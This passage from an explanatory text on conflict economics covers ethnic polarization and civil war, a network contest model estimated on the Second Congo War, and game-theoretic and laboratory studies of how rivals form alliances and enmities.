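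Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested both measures together using data on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, divided into five-year periods to give 1,125 observations. In their main test, a country counted as being in conflict if fighting between its government and an internal opponent killed at least 25 people in at least one year of the period. They took ethnic groups from a list compiled by Fearon and measured the distance between groups by how much their languages differed. They also controlled for population, income, oil and diamonds, terrain, democracy and conflict in the previous period.

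The table shows how the estimated chance of conflict changes when a country moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile of each measure, with everything else held at its average.

| Threshold for conflict | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| 25 deaths in a year | 13% to 29% | 12% to 25% |
| 1,000 deaths in a year | under 3% to almost 10% | about 3% to 6% |

These effects are large, but they are correlations and don't prove cause. The result for polarization also held when Esteban and colleagues left out Africa, Asia or Latin America, and when they looked at the outbreak of new conflicts, which the theory doesn't cover. Clear exceptions included China and Haiti, which had conflicts despite low scores on both measures.

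The theory also predicts that polarization matters more where the prize is public and fractionalization matters more where it is private. To test this, Esteban and colleagues used oil reserves to represent private prizes. For public prizes, they used autocracy and a lack of political and civil rights, reasoning that controlling the state is worth more when rulers face fewer limits. Polarization combined with public prizes predicted conflict, and so did fractionalization combined with private ones. Once they included these combinations, neither measure was a reliable positive predictor by itself. The pattern also held when they added a measure of cohesion based on survey answers about community and helping others, although they had this data for only 53 countries.

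This result supports the theory more strongly than the first, because many theories could explain a link between ethnic division and violence, but few would predict this pattern. But the proxies for the prizes are crude. Oil money is something to fight over, but it can also pay for weapons, and winning control of an autocratic state may bring plenty of private wealth.

The estimate for the third measure in the full formula fits less well. This measure is a version of the Gini index that is like polarization but without the squaring. Its weight is proportional to (1 − α) divided by the size of the population, so the weight should be positive or zero if people care about fellow members no more than about themselves, but the estimate was negative. Esteban and colleagues suggest that only unusually cohesive groups get as far as open conflict. That could explain a value close to zero, but a negative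 one would mean that people care more about each fellow member's welfare than about their own.

### Measuring the distance between groups

Esteban and colleagues didn't use opinion surveys to measure distance, because a history of fighting can itself drive opinions apart. They used the family tree of languages instead. If s is the number of branches that two languages share, divided by the maximum of 15, the distance between them is

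1 − s^δ

Spanish shares seven branches with Catalan and none with Basque. With δ = 0.05, the value in the main test, Spanish is 0.04 from Catalan and 1 from Basque. With δ = 0.5, which Fearon used, the distance from Catalan rises to 0.32. When δ is low, the measure therefore counts related languages as almost identical and mostly reflects divisions between language families.

The choice of δ makes little difference with Fearon's groups, but it matters if every language counts as a separate group. Fearon lists four ethnic groups in Mexico, whereas the language catalogue *Ethnologue* lists 291 living languages. When Esteban and colleagues switched to the catalogue, polarization still predicted conflict as long as δ was low, but fractionalization no longer did. Polarization also stopped predicting conflict when they treated all languages as equally far apart. This suggests that the polarization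 measure must include distance when the groups are very finely divided.

Measures of polarization based on language can also miss the division that matters. Hutus and Tutsis in Rwanda speak the same language, so the linguistic distance between them is zero and adds nothing to Rwanda's measured polarization, despite the genocide of 1994.

The preprint *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* uses survey answers from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022 to compare the values of groups divided by region, ethnicity, religion, education and income. Surveys could detect differences that measures based on language miss, but they again leave open whether past conflict caused those differences.

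Arbatli, Ashraf and colleagues argue in *Diversity and Conflict* that diversity within each ethnic group matters more for civil conflict than the two standard measures, fractionalization and polarization between groups. They trace this diversity to early human migration. Esteban and Ray's model can't represent diversity within a group because it assumes that all members want the same thing.

### Small groups and large groups

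Mayoral and Ray (2022), in *Groups in conflict*, looked at individual groups instead of whole countries. In their model, a group can accept an equal division of the prize or fight the rest of society for all of it.

Suppose the prize is oil worth 1 per person in the country, and effort has the same cost as before. A group with 10 per cent of the population wins a quarter of the time, and victory is worth 10 to each member. Each member can expect to win 2.5 and spend about 0.94 on effort, which leaves 1.56, compared with 1 in peace. Under the model's formulas, groups with less than 25 per cent of the population prefer to fight. If the prize is public and a peaceful settlement gives each side half of what it wants, only a group with more than about 62 per cent prefers to fight.

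Mayoral and Ray compared these predictions with the share of years that ethnic groups spent in armed conflict between 1960 and 2006. Group size alone made no significant difference. But larger groups fought relatively less when their homelands had more oil, and relatively more in countries where people had fewer political and civil rights. This supports the explanation behind the country results, since the theory distinguishes public from private prizes by how group size affects conflict. The evidence isn't fully independent, because they again used oil and a lack of rights to represent the prizes.

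The model also does not explain why a government would not offer an oil-rich minority more than an equal share. Since fighting is wasteful, some offer would leave both sides better off than fighting. Mayoral and Ray reply that a government facing many possible rebels may not be able to satisfy all of them at once.

### Where the groups come from

All of these tests take a list of groups as given, but people can divide themselves by class, religion, region or language. In *On the Salience of Ethnic Conflict*, Esteban and Ray (2008) model a society in which either class or ethnic groups can form, and argue that inequality within ethnic groups helps explain why so many conflicts are ethnic. In a group with both rich and poor members, some can fund a conflict and others will fight for pay, whereas a rebellion of the poor has many potential fighters but little money to pay them.

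Some later evidence supports this. Bakshi and Dasgupta, in *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision*, cite a 2019 study by Huber and Mayoral that found more severe civil wars where inequality within groups was higher. The evidence on inequality between groups is less consistent. Several studies link larger income gaps to conflict, but Mitra and Ray found that conflict between Hindus and Muslims in India intensified when the gap narrowed.

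Political borders also affect which divisions matter. Suppose a country has ten equally large groups at a distance of 1 from each other, and a different pair of them lives in each of its five regions. National polarization is only 0.09, but every region has the highest possible level, 0.25. Bleaney and Dimico, in *Ethnic diversity and conflict*, point out that many regions are much more polarized than the country they belong to, which makes conflict more likely to stay local. They also note that the choice between polarization and fractionalization matters only in fairly diverse countries. With two groups at a distance of 1, fractionalization is always twice polarization, so comparing such countries can't show which measure is the better guide.

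In *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions*, Bazzi and Gudgeon study how conflict changed in Indonesia when the government redrew many local borders but the population stayed where it was. New districts that followed group lines could reduce conflict. But where the new borders increased polarization, the gains disappeared or conflict rose, especially around elections in which the winner took control of the local government.

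## Allies and enemies in the Second Congo War

A civil war can involve dozens of armed groups with different allies and enemies. In *Networks in Conflict*, König, Rohner and colleagues (2017) modelled this as a Tullock contest in which a group's effort also strengthens its allies and weakens its enemies. They estimated both effects from records of the Second Congo War and calculated how much less fighting there would have been without particular groups or feuds.

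The war grew out of the Rwandan genocide of 1994. After the Hutu-led government lost power, over a million Hutus, including many of the killers, fled to what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Rwanda and Uganda then backed a rebellion that made Laurent-Désiré Kabila president of Congo in 1997. When he ordered their troops to leave, they armed a new rebel movement, the Rally for Congolese Democracy (RCD), and a second war began in 1998. Angola, Zimbabwe and several other countries sided with Kabila, as did the main Hutu force, the FDLR. In an earlier draft of *Networks in Conflict*, König, Rohner and colleagues (2015) cite estimates of three to five million deaths. The war officially ended in 2003, but fighting continued.

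The groups never formed two stable camps. Rwanda and Uganda fought each other around the Congolese city of Kisangani in 1999 and 2000, and over 600 civilians died. The RCD split into a Goma faction that Rwanda supported and a Kisangani faction that Uganda supported. Militias on the government's side also fought one another.

### How links change the amount of fighting

In the model, a group's strength is

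own effort + β × (allies' total effort) − γ × (enemies' total effort)

and its share of the prize is its strength divided by the sum of everyone's strengths. The prize is control of land and natural resources. Allies don't pool what they win. Each group pays for its own effort and keeps its own share, so allies are still competing with each other.

Suppose a group has a allies and e enemies, and the prize is worth 1. One more unit of effort raises its own strength by 1 and each ally's by β, and lowers each enemy's by γ. The sum of all strengths, S, therefore rises by

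D = 1 + βa − γe

If the group's own strength is s, its share s/S rises at the rate (S − Ds)/S², and the best effort is where this equals 1. When all n groups have the same numbers of allies and enemies, each has s = S/n, and the condition becomes S = 1 − D/n. Each group's strength is also D times its effort, so total effort is S/D, or

1/(1 + βa − γe) − 1/n

Without links, this is 1 − 1/n, as in an ordinary Tullock contest with r = 1. For four groups with β = γ = 0.2, the totals are as follows.

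| Each group's links | Total effort |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| One ally | 0.58 |
| Three allies | 0.38 |
| One ally and two enemies | 1.00 |
| Three enemies | 2.25 |

Having allies makes effort less worthwhile for a group, because part of that effort helps the allies, who are also its competitors. Having enemies makes effort more worthwhile, because it also weakens competitors. If all the groups were allies and β were 1, they would all be equally strong whatever any of them did, so none would make any effort. In their draft, König and colleagues compare this case to Rousseau's harmonious society, and a network made up only of enemies to Hobbes's war of all against all.

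The last row of the table would be impossible in an ordinary Tullock contest, because groups that expected to lose money would stay out. Here each group loses about 0.31 but can't leave without a penalty. A group whose strength falls below zero has to accept defeat, and under the model's assumptions defeat brings very large losses because other groups would loot its territory.

### Do allies win more?

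In the standard contest, two of three equal rivals gain nothing by forming an alliance, but in this model an alliance benefits its members. The table shows three groups with β = γ = 0.2.

| | No links | 1 and 2 are allies | 1 and 2 are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of 1 and of 2 | 0.222 | 0.163 | 0.319 |
| Share of 1 and of 2 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Payoff of 1 and of 2 | 0.111 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
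| Payoff of 3 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.082 |
| Total effort | 0.667 | 0.560 | 0.842 |

König and colleagues write that a group with more allies gets a larger share of the prize and a group with more enemies gets a smaller one. Their formula implies the opposite in this example. The condition for the best effort gives s = S(1 − S)/D, so the group with the larger D is weaker. The allies gain because they exert less effort, and the third group gains almost as much because it faces less effort from them. Enemies win a larger share but exert so much effort that they are worse off.

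A group's position in the network matters as well as its number of links. In the draft's example, five groups are in a line, each linked only to the groups beside it. If the links are enmities and γ is 0.07, the middle group exerts effort of 0.197, its neighbours 0.195 and the end groups 0.171. The middle group has as many enemies as its neighbours do, but its enemies put in more effort. Removing the middle group cuts total effort from 0.93 to 0.83, while removing an end group cuts it only to 0.87. If the links are alliances, removing an end group reduces total effort the most.

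Boosey and Brown (2021), in *Contests with Network Externalities*, study a related contest in which a player's victory, rather than their effort, benefits or harms the players linked to them. Suppose four players each have one neighbour, and a neighbour's victory is worth 0.2 to them. By the same method as before, total effort is 0.70, compared with 0.58 when a fifth of each ally's effort spills over. If a neighbour's victory instead costs them 0.2, total effort is 0.80, compared with 1.00 when each group has one enemy in König and colleagues' model. The better model for a war depends on whether allies help each other on the battlefield or mainly benefit from each other's success.

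### Counting clashes and coding links

The data cover 80 groups from 1998 to 2010: four branches of the Congolese state's forces, 47 Congolese militias, 11 foreign armies and 18 foreign militias. König and colleagues took 4,676 violent events from ACLED, a database of conflicts compiled mainly from news and charity reports. They measured a group's effort by the number of events it took part in each year, so a skirmish counts as much as a major battle. Groups averaged about six events a year.

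They used four expert sources to decide which groups were allies or enemies, taking account of political and logistical support as well as joint fighting. These sources had little information on small militias, so they used ACLED to fill the gaps. Two groups counted as enemies if they had fought each other at least twice and had never fought on the same side. They counted as allies if they had fought on the same side at least once and had clashed with each other no more than once. All other pairs were neutral.

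This gave 96 alliances and 118 enmities among 3,160 possible pairs. The average group had 2.4 allies and about three enemies. König and colleagues report 192 alliances and 236 enmities because they count each pair twice.

In their main analysis, König and colleagues kept the links between groups fixed for the whole period. But ACLED divides Rwanda into one group before its break with Uganda in 1999 and another after it. It also divides the Congolese army at Laurent Kabila's assassination in 2001, after which his son Joseph took over. They kept these divisions, so they could treat Rwanda as Uganda's ally at first and its enemy later.

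### Rain as a source of evidence

If two enemies both fight more in the same year, either may have provoked the other, or something else may have provoked both. König and colleagues therefore needed something that changed how much one group fought without directly affecting the other, and they used rainfall. In a wet year, farm work pays better, which makes it harder for armed groups to recruit, and muddy roads make it harder for them to move.

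The equation they estimated comes from a property of the model. In equilibrium, a group's strength depends on the pattern of links and not on its weapons or its circumstances that year. If its allies do more, it can do less and remain as strong. If its enemies do more, it has to do more too. For each group and year, this gives

effort = a constant for the group − β × (allies' effort) + γ × (enemies' effort) + the effect of local conditions

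König and colleagues acknowledge that the same property has a strange implication. A group with better weapons makes less effort instead of getting a larger share of the prize.

They measured rain at the centre of the area where each group operated, then tested whether a group fought less when more rain had fallen on its enemies. They controlled for rain in the group's own area because nearby groups often have the same weather.

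The method fails if rain on an enemy affects the group in some other way. A drought could raise food prices across the country, but Congo's regions traded little with each other. Drought could also drive refugees into another group's area, but König and colleagues cite evidence that only 0.7 per cent of migrants were fleeing natural disasters. Fighting might destroy rain gauges and create a false link between violence and dry weather. The researchers compared the gauges with satellite measurements and found no sign that local violence affected the readings.

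### The size of the effects

In König and colleagues' preferred estimate, a group takes part in about eight more clashes if its enemies take part in 100 more (γ = 0.083), and about 11 fewer if its allies take part in 100 more (β = 0.114). A later sentence in the paper swaps the two values, but the regression table and *Supplement to "Networks in Conflict"* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) both match the values given here.

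They also tested the effect of fighting by neutral groups, which should be zero according to the model. The estimate was 0.004 and not statistically significant. This is reassuring because a general rise in violence across the country would probably have affected this estimate too.

The table shows how the estimates change under other methods.

| | Effect of enemies' fighting | Effect of allies' fighting |
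|---|---|---|
| Without using rainfall | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| Preferred estimate | 0.083 | −0.114 |
| Battles only | 0.081 | −0.117 |
| Leaving out clashes that involved the group itself | 0.063 | −0.110 |
| Treating the Congolese army as one group | 0.040 | −0.058 |
| Links from 1998–2002, fighting from 2003–2010 | 0.147 | 0.002 |

A clash between two enemies adds one to both groups' measured effort, which could make each seem to respond to the other. The fourth row leaves these clashes out, which lowers the enemy effect by about a quarter.

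The last two rows are more worrying. Merging the army's two periods into one group roughly halves both effects, although nothing about the fighting has changed. The ally effect disappears when the links come from earlier years than the fighting. König and colleagues coded many links from the same clashes they used to measure effort, and only this test separates the two in time. But the test has fewer observations, and some alliances may have ended by 2003 or may not appear in the data before then.

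Satellite rainfall data raise further doubts about the enemy effect. Using either of two satellite series alone, estimates of this effect range from about 0.02 to 0.20 and are often not significant. The ally effect stays negative throughout. König and colleagues point out that the satellite measures are cruder than the gauges.

Mistakes in coding the links would probably cause the estimates to understate the true effects. When König and colleagues miscoded links in simulated data, a 10 per cent error rate lowered the estimate of β by 12 per cent and that of γ by 23 per cent. Recoding disputed relationships, such as that between Rwanda and Uganda, made little difference.

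The evidence is fairly good that groups fought more when their enemies did, and reasonably good that they fought less when their allies fought more, apart from the test with earlier links. The sizes of these effects are much less certain, and the policy calculations depend on them.

### Removing one group

König and colleagues used the estimates to calculate how the remaining groups would change their efforts if one group left the war. They did not consider removing the Congolese army. The table shows six of the groups whose exit would have the largest effects.

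| Group removed | Enemies | Allies | Share of all fighting | Fall in total fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCD-Goma | 14 | 4 | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| RCD-Kisangani | 13 | 5 | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Rwanda | 17 | 9 | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Lord's Resistance Army | 6 | 1 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| FDLR | 5 | 6 | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Mayi-Mayi militias | 6 | 7 | 5.7% | 4.6% |

Removing RCD-Goma cuts fighting by almost twice the group's own share, because its 14 enemies can fight less and only four allies have to fight more to replace its help. The FDLR has more allies than enemies, so removing it makes less difference than its activity would suggest. Removing both Rwanda and RCD-Goma cuts fighting by 24 per cent, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

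These rankings are fragile. In the 2015 draft, which used 85 groups and a different coding of links, removing RCD-Kisangani increased total violence and removing the FDLR cut it by 14 per cent. This made the FDLR the better target of the two, whereas RCD-Kisangani is the better target in the published version.

The theory behind the calculations also has a gap. König and colleagues prove that the equilibrium in which every group fights is the only one, but the proof requires γ times the number of enemies to be below 1 for every group. With γ at 0.083, a group can have at most 12 enemies, and RCD-Goma had 14. Other equilibria, in which some groups accept defeat, might therefore exist, but the calculations assume that every remaining group keeps fighting.

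### Arms embargoes and peace deals

An arms embargo on a group reduces total fighting much less than removing the group does. König and colleagues modelled an embargo as a tenfold increase in the cost of each unit of effort. The target typically reduced its fighting by 40 to 60 per cent, but other groups fought more. Total fighting fell by 3 per cent under an embargo on RCD-Goma and by 2 per cent under one on RCD-Kisangani, and it rose under embargoes on some other groups.

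Extending a severe embargo to more groups can make it less effective. When the embargo raised costs modestly, targeting six groups worked best, but when it raised them to at least 17 times their normal level, targeting only one was best. In one example, adding a second target cut that group's fighting by a quarter, but the others fought more and RCD-Goma recovered some of its activity. These results assume that the embargo doesn't drive its targets out of the war. If it did, it would have the same effect as removing them.

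Peace between enemies works better in the model, where turning every enmity into a neutral relationship would reduce fighting by 65 per cent. That is hardly realistic, so König and colleagues also considered peace between the Congolese army and one opponent at a time.

| Opponent | Its clashes with the army, as a share of all fighting | Fall in total fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 1.0% | 6.3% |
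| RCD-Goma | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| RCD-Kisangani | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Uganda | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| CNDP | 3.8% | 1.9% |

Peace between Congo and Rwanda prevents far more fighting than took place between their two armies. Neither army has to match the other's effort any longer, so their other enemies can also fight less. The CNDP, a rebel group allied with Rwanda, is an exception.

The results for very small groups are hard to believe. The Lobala militia took part in about 0.1 per cent of all fighting, but in the model, peace between it and the army lowers the total by 1.7 per cent. The model assumes that a group has to offset a fraction of everything its enemy does, including operations against other groups hundreds of miles away. Peace with an enemy as active as the army therefore greatly reduces even a tiny militia's effort. The model also allows effort to be negative, since its zero point is arbitrary,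 so part of the predicted gain may come from militias whose effort falls below zero.

Peace among many groups also has large effects. Reconciling the groups in Ituri, a north-eastern province where Hema and Lendu militias fought, lowers the total by 10 per cent, slightly more than removing them does. The total falls by 21 per cent if all relationships between Hutu and Tutsi groups become neutral and those within each ethnicity become alliances.

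### Did groups choose their allies for the payoff?

All these calculations keep the remaining links fixed, but if Rwanda had left the war, some groups might have changed sides. To predict such changes, König and colleagues needed to know why groups were allies or enemies.

In the example with three groups, an alliance raises both groups' payoffs and an enmity lowers both. Groups that chose their links only for the payoff from the contest would have no reason to make enemies. Over 90 per cent of pairs in the war were neutral, but the rest included more enmities than alliances. König and colleagues suggest that harmful feuds persist because of history, such as grievances from past conflicts.

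They tested this more formally by checking whether alliances were more common among pairs of groups that had more to gain from them. In their model, each pair picks the relationship that gives the two groups the greatest combined benefit. That benefit depends on their payoffs from the contest, the distance between them, their ethnicity, their common allies and enemies, each group's general tendency to make friends or enemies, and a random element.

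In the supplement, König and colleagues report a coefficient on contest payoffs of 0.000, which was not significant. Links to third groups were much more informative. The table gives the effects of these links on the odds of an enmity or alliance compared with a neutral relationship.

| For each third group that is | Odds of enmity | Odds of alliance |
|---|---|---|
| an enemy of both | −32% | +53% |
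| an ally of one and an enemy of the other | +57% | −52% |
| an ally of both | no clear effect | −41% |

Two groups were more likely to be allies if they had a common enemy, but less likely if they had a common ally, which fits the many conflicting loyalties in this war. Groups near each other were more likely to be either allies or enemies. A Hutu group and a Tutsi group had almost four times the usual odds of being enemies, but belonging to the same ethnic group had no clear effect.

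This is a serious problem for any theory in which groups choose links to increase their winnings from a contest like this one, but it is weaker evidence against strategic choice in general. König and colleagues calculated the payoffs from their own model for an average year, with all other links unchanged. This measure would miss the benefits to a militia that might join Rwanda for weapons, or for protection over the next ten years. The effect of common enemies may itself reflect strategy, but the test counts it separately from the payoffs.

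König and colleagues treat the result as support for keeping the network fixed in their main analysis. An arms embargo, for example, changes payoffs but not which groups are enemies, so it would cause no realignment in their model. Removing a group can cause realignment because it takes away common enemies and allies.

### When the survivors change sides

König and colleagues therefore repeated the removals and let every remaining pair of groups reconsider its relationship. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with different random elements consistent with the links that existed before the removal. The last column of the table gives the median result.

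| Groups removed | Share of all fighting | Fall with fixed links | Fall when links adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 foreign groups | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Rwanda, Uganda and their associates (10 groups) | 34% | 46% | 33% |
| Groups from the Hutu exodus (6) | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| Ituri groups (9) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Groups with more than five enemies (16) | 80% | 68% | 72% |

When all the foreign groups leave, the median simulation has eight fewer enmities and eight more alliances among the remaining groups. Accounting for these changes raises the estimated reduction in fighting from 27 to 41 per cent. When Rwanda, Uganda and their associates leave, there are four more enmities and four fewer alliances, which lowers the estimated reduction from 46 to 33 per cent.

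Common enemies may explain the difference. Many groups on the government's side shared an enemy in Rwanda and Uganda's network, and without it those groups have less reason to stay allied. Removing every foreign group also removes the government's foreign supporters, which eliminates many cases where one group's ally was another's enemy.

Letting links adjust can also raise or lower the effect of removing a single group. Rwanda's departure reduces fighting by 6.6 per cent with fixed links and 10.5 per cent when links adjust. For the Union of Congolese Patriots, a militia in Ituri, the reduction falls from 3.0 to 0.9 per cent. RCD-Goma is still the single group whose removal reduces fighting most, by 13.7 per cent.

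A peacekeeper choosing between the first two rows would therefore have to predict how the remaining groups would realign. Removing Rwanda and Uganda's network is better if the remaining groups keep their old allies and enemies, while removing all foreign groups is better if they don't. The predictions about realignment also assume that each pair of groups decides its relationship independently of the others, although one group's change of side could easily lead others to follow.

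## How rivals choose friends and enemies

König and colleagues treated the Congo war as one large contest, but rivals often fight several separate disputes at once. A government might face a neighbour on one border and rebels on another. In *Conflict networks*, Franke and Öztürk (2015) model such situations as a network in which each link is a Tullock contest between two rivals. Their network is fixed, but later economists let rivals choose whom to fight and whom to befriend.

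### Several fights at once

A country that sends more soldiers to its northern border has fewer left for the southern one. The model captures this by making each further unit of effort cost more than the last, wherever the rival uses it. In the examples below, a rival whose efforts add up to X bears a cost of X²/2, so the next unit costs X. The loser of each fight pays the winner 0.5, which makes winning worth 1 more than losing, and r = 1. If rival i spends x on a fight and its opponent spends y, i's best effort is where

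y/(x + y)² = Xᵢ

If each rival has d opponents, it spends 1/(2√d) on each fight, which is 0.5 with one opponent, 0.35 with two and 0.29 with three. Its total spending still rises, from 0.5 to 0.71 and then 0.87.

When three countries all fight each other, their total effort is 2.12. If two of them make peace, each concentrates on the third and spends 0.49 against it. The third still has two opponents and spends 0.35 on each, so it wins each fight only 41 per cent of the time. Total effort falls to 1.68, but the third country's expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

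Peace between two rivals can also increase total effort. In *Conflict networks*, Franke and Öztürk identify a class of networks in which settling a dispute always helps, but they warn that it may do harm in others. Suppose two armies fight each other, and each also fights 16 militias that have no other enemies. Peace between the armies saves 0.30 of effort. But both armies then fight the militias harder, and the militias fight back harder. Effort in those fights rises by 0.38, so total effort rises slightly, from 15.92 to 16.

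### How a change in one rival's strength spreads

*How strength asymmetries shape multi-sided conflicts* (Cortes-Corrales and Gorny, 2024) uses the same kind of model to study what happens when one rival becomes stronger or weaker. The table shows the model's results for three countries that all fight each other, when country 1's weapons become four times as effective or a quarter as effective.

| | Equal weapons | Country 1 stronger | Country 1 weaker |
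|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1's effort against each rival | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Each rival's effort against country 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Effort of 2 and 3 against each other | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Total effort | 2.12 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Either change makes the fights with country 1 lopsided, and both sides spend less on a lopsided fight. Countries 2 and 3 then have resources to spare and fight each other harder. Cortes-Corrales and Gorny find the same pattern in other networks where everyone has the same number of opponents, and in networks of two groups where each member fights everyone in the other group. Helping a weak rival catch up therefore raises total effort.

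By contrast, raising the value that one rival places on winning makes that rival spend more and raises total effort. Colombia is one example. For almost 15 years, the United States funded and trained the Colombian army, which was fighting several guerrilla groups and drug cartels, and there is some evidence that the conflict escalated. In the model, better weapons alone should have lowered total effort. But American money was also tied to dismantling drug production, which made rural areas more valuable to the government and could explain an escalation.

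Letting rivals choose how to divide their effort between fights sometimes doesn't change how much they spend in total. In *Effort Discrimination and Curvature of Contest Technology in Conflict Networks*, Sun, Xu and Zhou (2023) consider three rivals who compete in pairs for prizes of 5 and all together for a prize of 72. With r = 0.5, each rival spends 0.21 on each small contest and 2.63 on the large one. If a rule forced them to spend the same amount on every contest, each would spend 1.01 per contest. Each rival's total is 3.04 either way, and the payoffs are also the same. In the ratio form, the benefit of raising all of one's efforts by 1 per cent doesn't depend on how large they were, so the incentive to spend more in total stays the same. The result requires everyone to be in the same position in the network, and it fails for other success functions.

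Effort in one place can also help directly in another, for instance if a road lets troops move between two fronts. *Interconnected Contests* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou, 2025) studies two rivals who meet on many battlefields, each with its own network of such spillovers. If the two networks are identical, they don't change either side's chance of winning. With r = 1, a side whose effort costs half as much as its rival's still wins two-thirds of the time on every battlefield. If the rivals can choose their networks at no cost, both make all their effort usable everywhere. They then spend as much as they would in a single contest for all the prizes combined.

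### Choosing whom to fight

*A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (Huremović, 2019) lets players choose their opponents as well as their efforts. If each player takes the others' efforts as given, everyone ends up fighting everyone else. Any two players would both gain from peace, but peace is never stable in a Tullock contest.

Huremović therefore assumes that players have a little foresight. A player who considers starting a fight expects the new opponent to fight back, but ignores how everyone else will adjust. Attacking an equal is then pointless, because both would spend resources and neither would gain on average. But a player can gain by attacking someone who is already fighting others. Using the same costs and transfers as before, the table shows what happens when several players at peace with each other all fight the same victim.

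| Attackers | Each attacker's chance | Each attacker's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 59% | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.02 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.06 | −1.11 |

The victim would accept peace with any attacker. But when there are three or more attackers, each makes a profit and so has no reason to agree.

Huremović shows that if a network with any fighting is stable in this sense, the players must be divided into groups of different sizes. Members of the same group leave each other alone and fight everyone else. The largest group are attackers, who have the fewest opponents and are favourites in all their fights. The smallest group are victims. Any groups in between exploit the smaller groups and lose to the larger ones. In such a network, mediation that makes draws more likely can raise total spending if the groups are unequal enough.

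### Ganging up

In Huremović's model, players on the same side only leave each other alone. In *Friends and enemies*, Hiller (2017) adds friendships that make players stronger. Both players must agree to a friendship, but either can start a fight. A player's total strength is its own starting strength plus that of its friends, so if everyone starts with a strength of 1, a player with two friends has a total of 3.

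Stronger players take resources from weaker enemies. With the ratio form, a player of strength nᵢ gets

nᵢʳ/(nᵢʳ + nⱼʳ) − ½

from an enemy of strength nⱼ, and the enemy loses the same amount. Starting a fight also costs the attacker something, and Hiller allows for a further cost to both sides. Friendship brings no direct benefit.

With five players, r = 1 and a cost of 0.02 for each attack, three patterns are Nash equilibria.

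| Pattern | Each stronger player | Each weaker player | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are friends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three against two | 0.16 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Four against one | 0.28 | −1.20 | −0.08 |

Universal friendship is best for the group as a whole, because fighting uses up some resources and only redistributes the rest. But no equilibrium is better for everybody than another. Moving from four against one to peace would make the victim better off and leave each of the others 0.28 worse off.

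Hiller proves that every equilibrium has one of two forms. Either all players are friends, or they form camps of different strengths, with friendship inside each camp and hostility between camps. No player attacks someone equally strong or stronger, because befriending that player would take fewer resources and add to its own strength. Strong players also want to attack the same victims, since they can take more from a victim with fewer friends. If the amount taken did not depend on the victim's strength, this reason to coordinate would disappear and less orderly patterns could be stable.

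Some camps break up because a member gains by changing one relationship. Suppose an attack in the five-player example costs 0.05 instead of 0.02. When three players exploit two, each of the three gets 0.10. If one of the three befriended one of the weaker pair, it could still exploit the other with a strength of 4 and would get 0.117.

When r is small enough, there are at most two camps. More than two can survive if r is large, but each must have more members than all the weaker camps combined, as with camps of 1, 2 and 4. With camps of 1, 2 and 3, a member of the middle camp could befriend the lone player and become as strong as the members of the top camp.

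Hiller also asks which equilibria survive if several players can change their links together. Only the equilibrium in which everyone else attacks a single victim can survive, and it doesn't always. With four bullies and an attack cost of 0.02, three of them could turn on the fourth and raise their payoffs from 0.28 to 0.46. A high enough attack cost would remove this gain.

The model's main weakness is that players don't choose how hard to fight. Two allies always have a strength of 2, whereas in the Tullock contest with three rivals, free riding cancelled out the benefit of an alliance. The model also rules out a standoff between two evenly matched camps, because players of equal strength are always friends. Allmis's ideological factions choose effort as well as links. Huremović's players also choose their efforts, yet they too end up in groups of unequal size with peace inside each group.

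### Structural balance

Sociologists had described similar patterns long before. Structural balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider began in 1946, assumes that people try to make their friendships and enmities consistent. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) lists the rules: a friend of a friend is a friend, an enemy of an enemy is a friend, and a friend of an enemy is an enemy. Cartwright and Harary proved in 1956 that if every two people are either friends or enemies, the only balanced patterns are universal friendship and two hostile camps. In 1967 Davis showed that more than two camps are possible if three players can all be enemies of one another.

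Most models of how balance arises assume that people follow some rule for changing their links. In *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, for instance, people tend to repair unbalanced triangles. The review *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) places Hiller's model in a smaller group of models in which balance results from strategy. His players have no preference for consistency and share enemies with their friends because doing so benefits them.

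Hiller cites a 2012 study of schoolchildren by Huitsing and colleagues that fits this explanation. Children who bullied the same victims tended to like each other, and so did many children with the same bullies. The researchers did not find balance in general likes and dislikes, which suggests that bullying may produce it. The Congo war only partly fits the theory, because common enemies made an alliance more likely but common allies made one less likely.

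### Peace and bullying in the laboratory

In *How Alliances Form and Conflict Ensues*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of Hiller's model on 84 students in Nanjing. The students played 20 rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. They had between 75 and 105 seconds to send or remove friendly and hostile links to each other on a shared screen. Only the links in place at the end counted, and nobody knew exactly when that would be.

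Each player began a round with 70 points. In each hostile relationship, the player with more friends gained 10 points for each extra friend, and the other player lost the same number. Sending a friendly link took no points from the sender, while sending a hostile one took 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, depending on the round. If all four players were friends, each kept 70 points. If three friends attacked the fourth player when a hostile link took 3 points, each attacker ended with 87 points and the victim with 10.

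Of the 420 final networks, 44.5 per cent had no hostile links and 46.4 per cent had three players bullying one. The model predicts that two players can profitably break the peace by attacking a third when the cost of attack is below 10, but need another ally when it is above 10. The ratio of peaceful to bullying groups rose gradually from 0.68 at a cost of 3 to 0.98 at a cost of 9, then jumped to 2.08 at a cost of 11.

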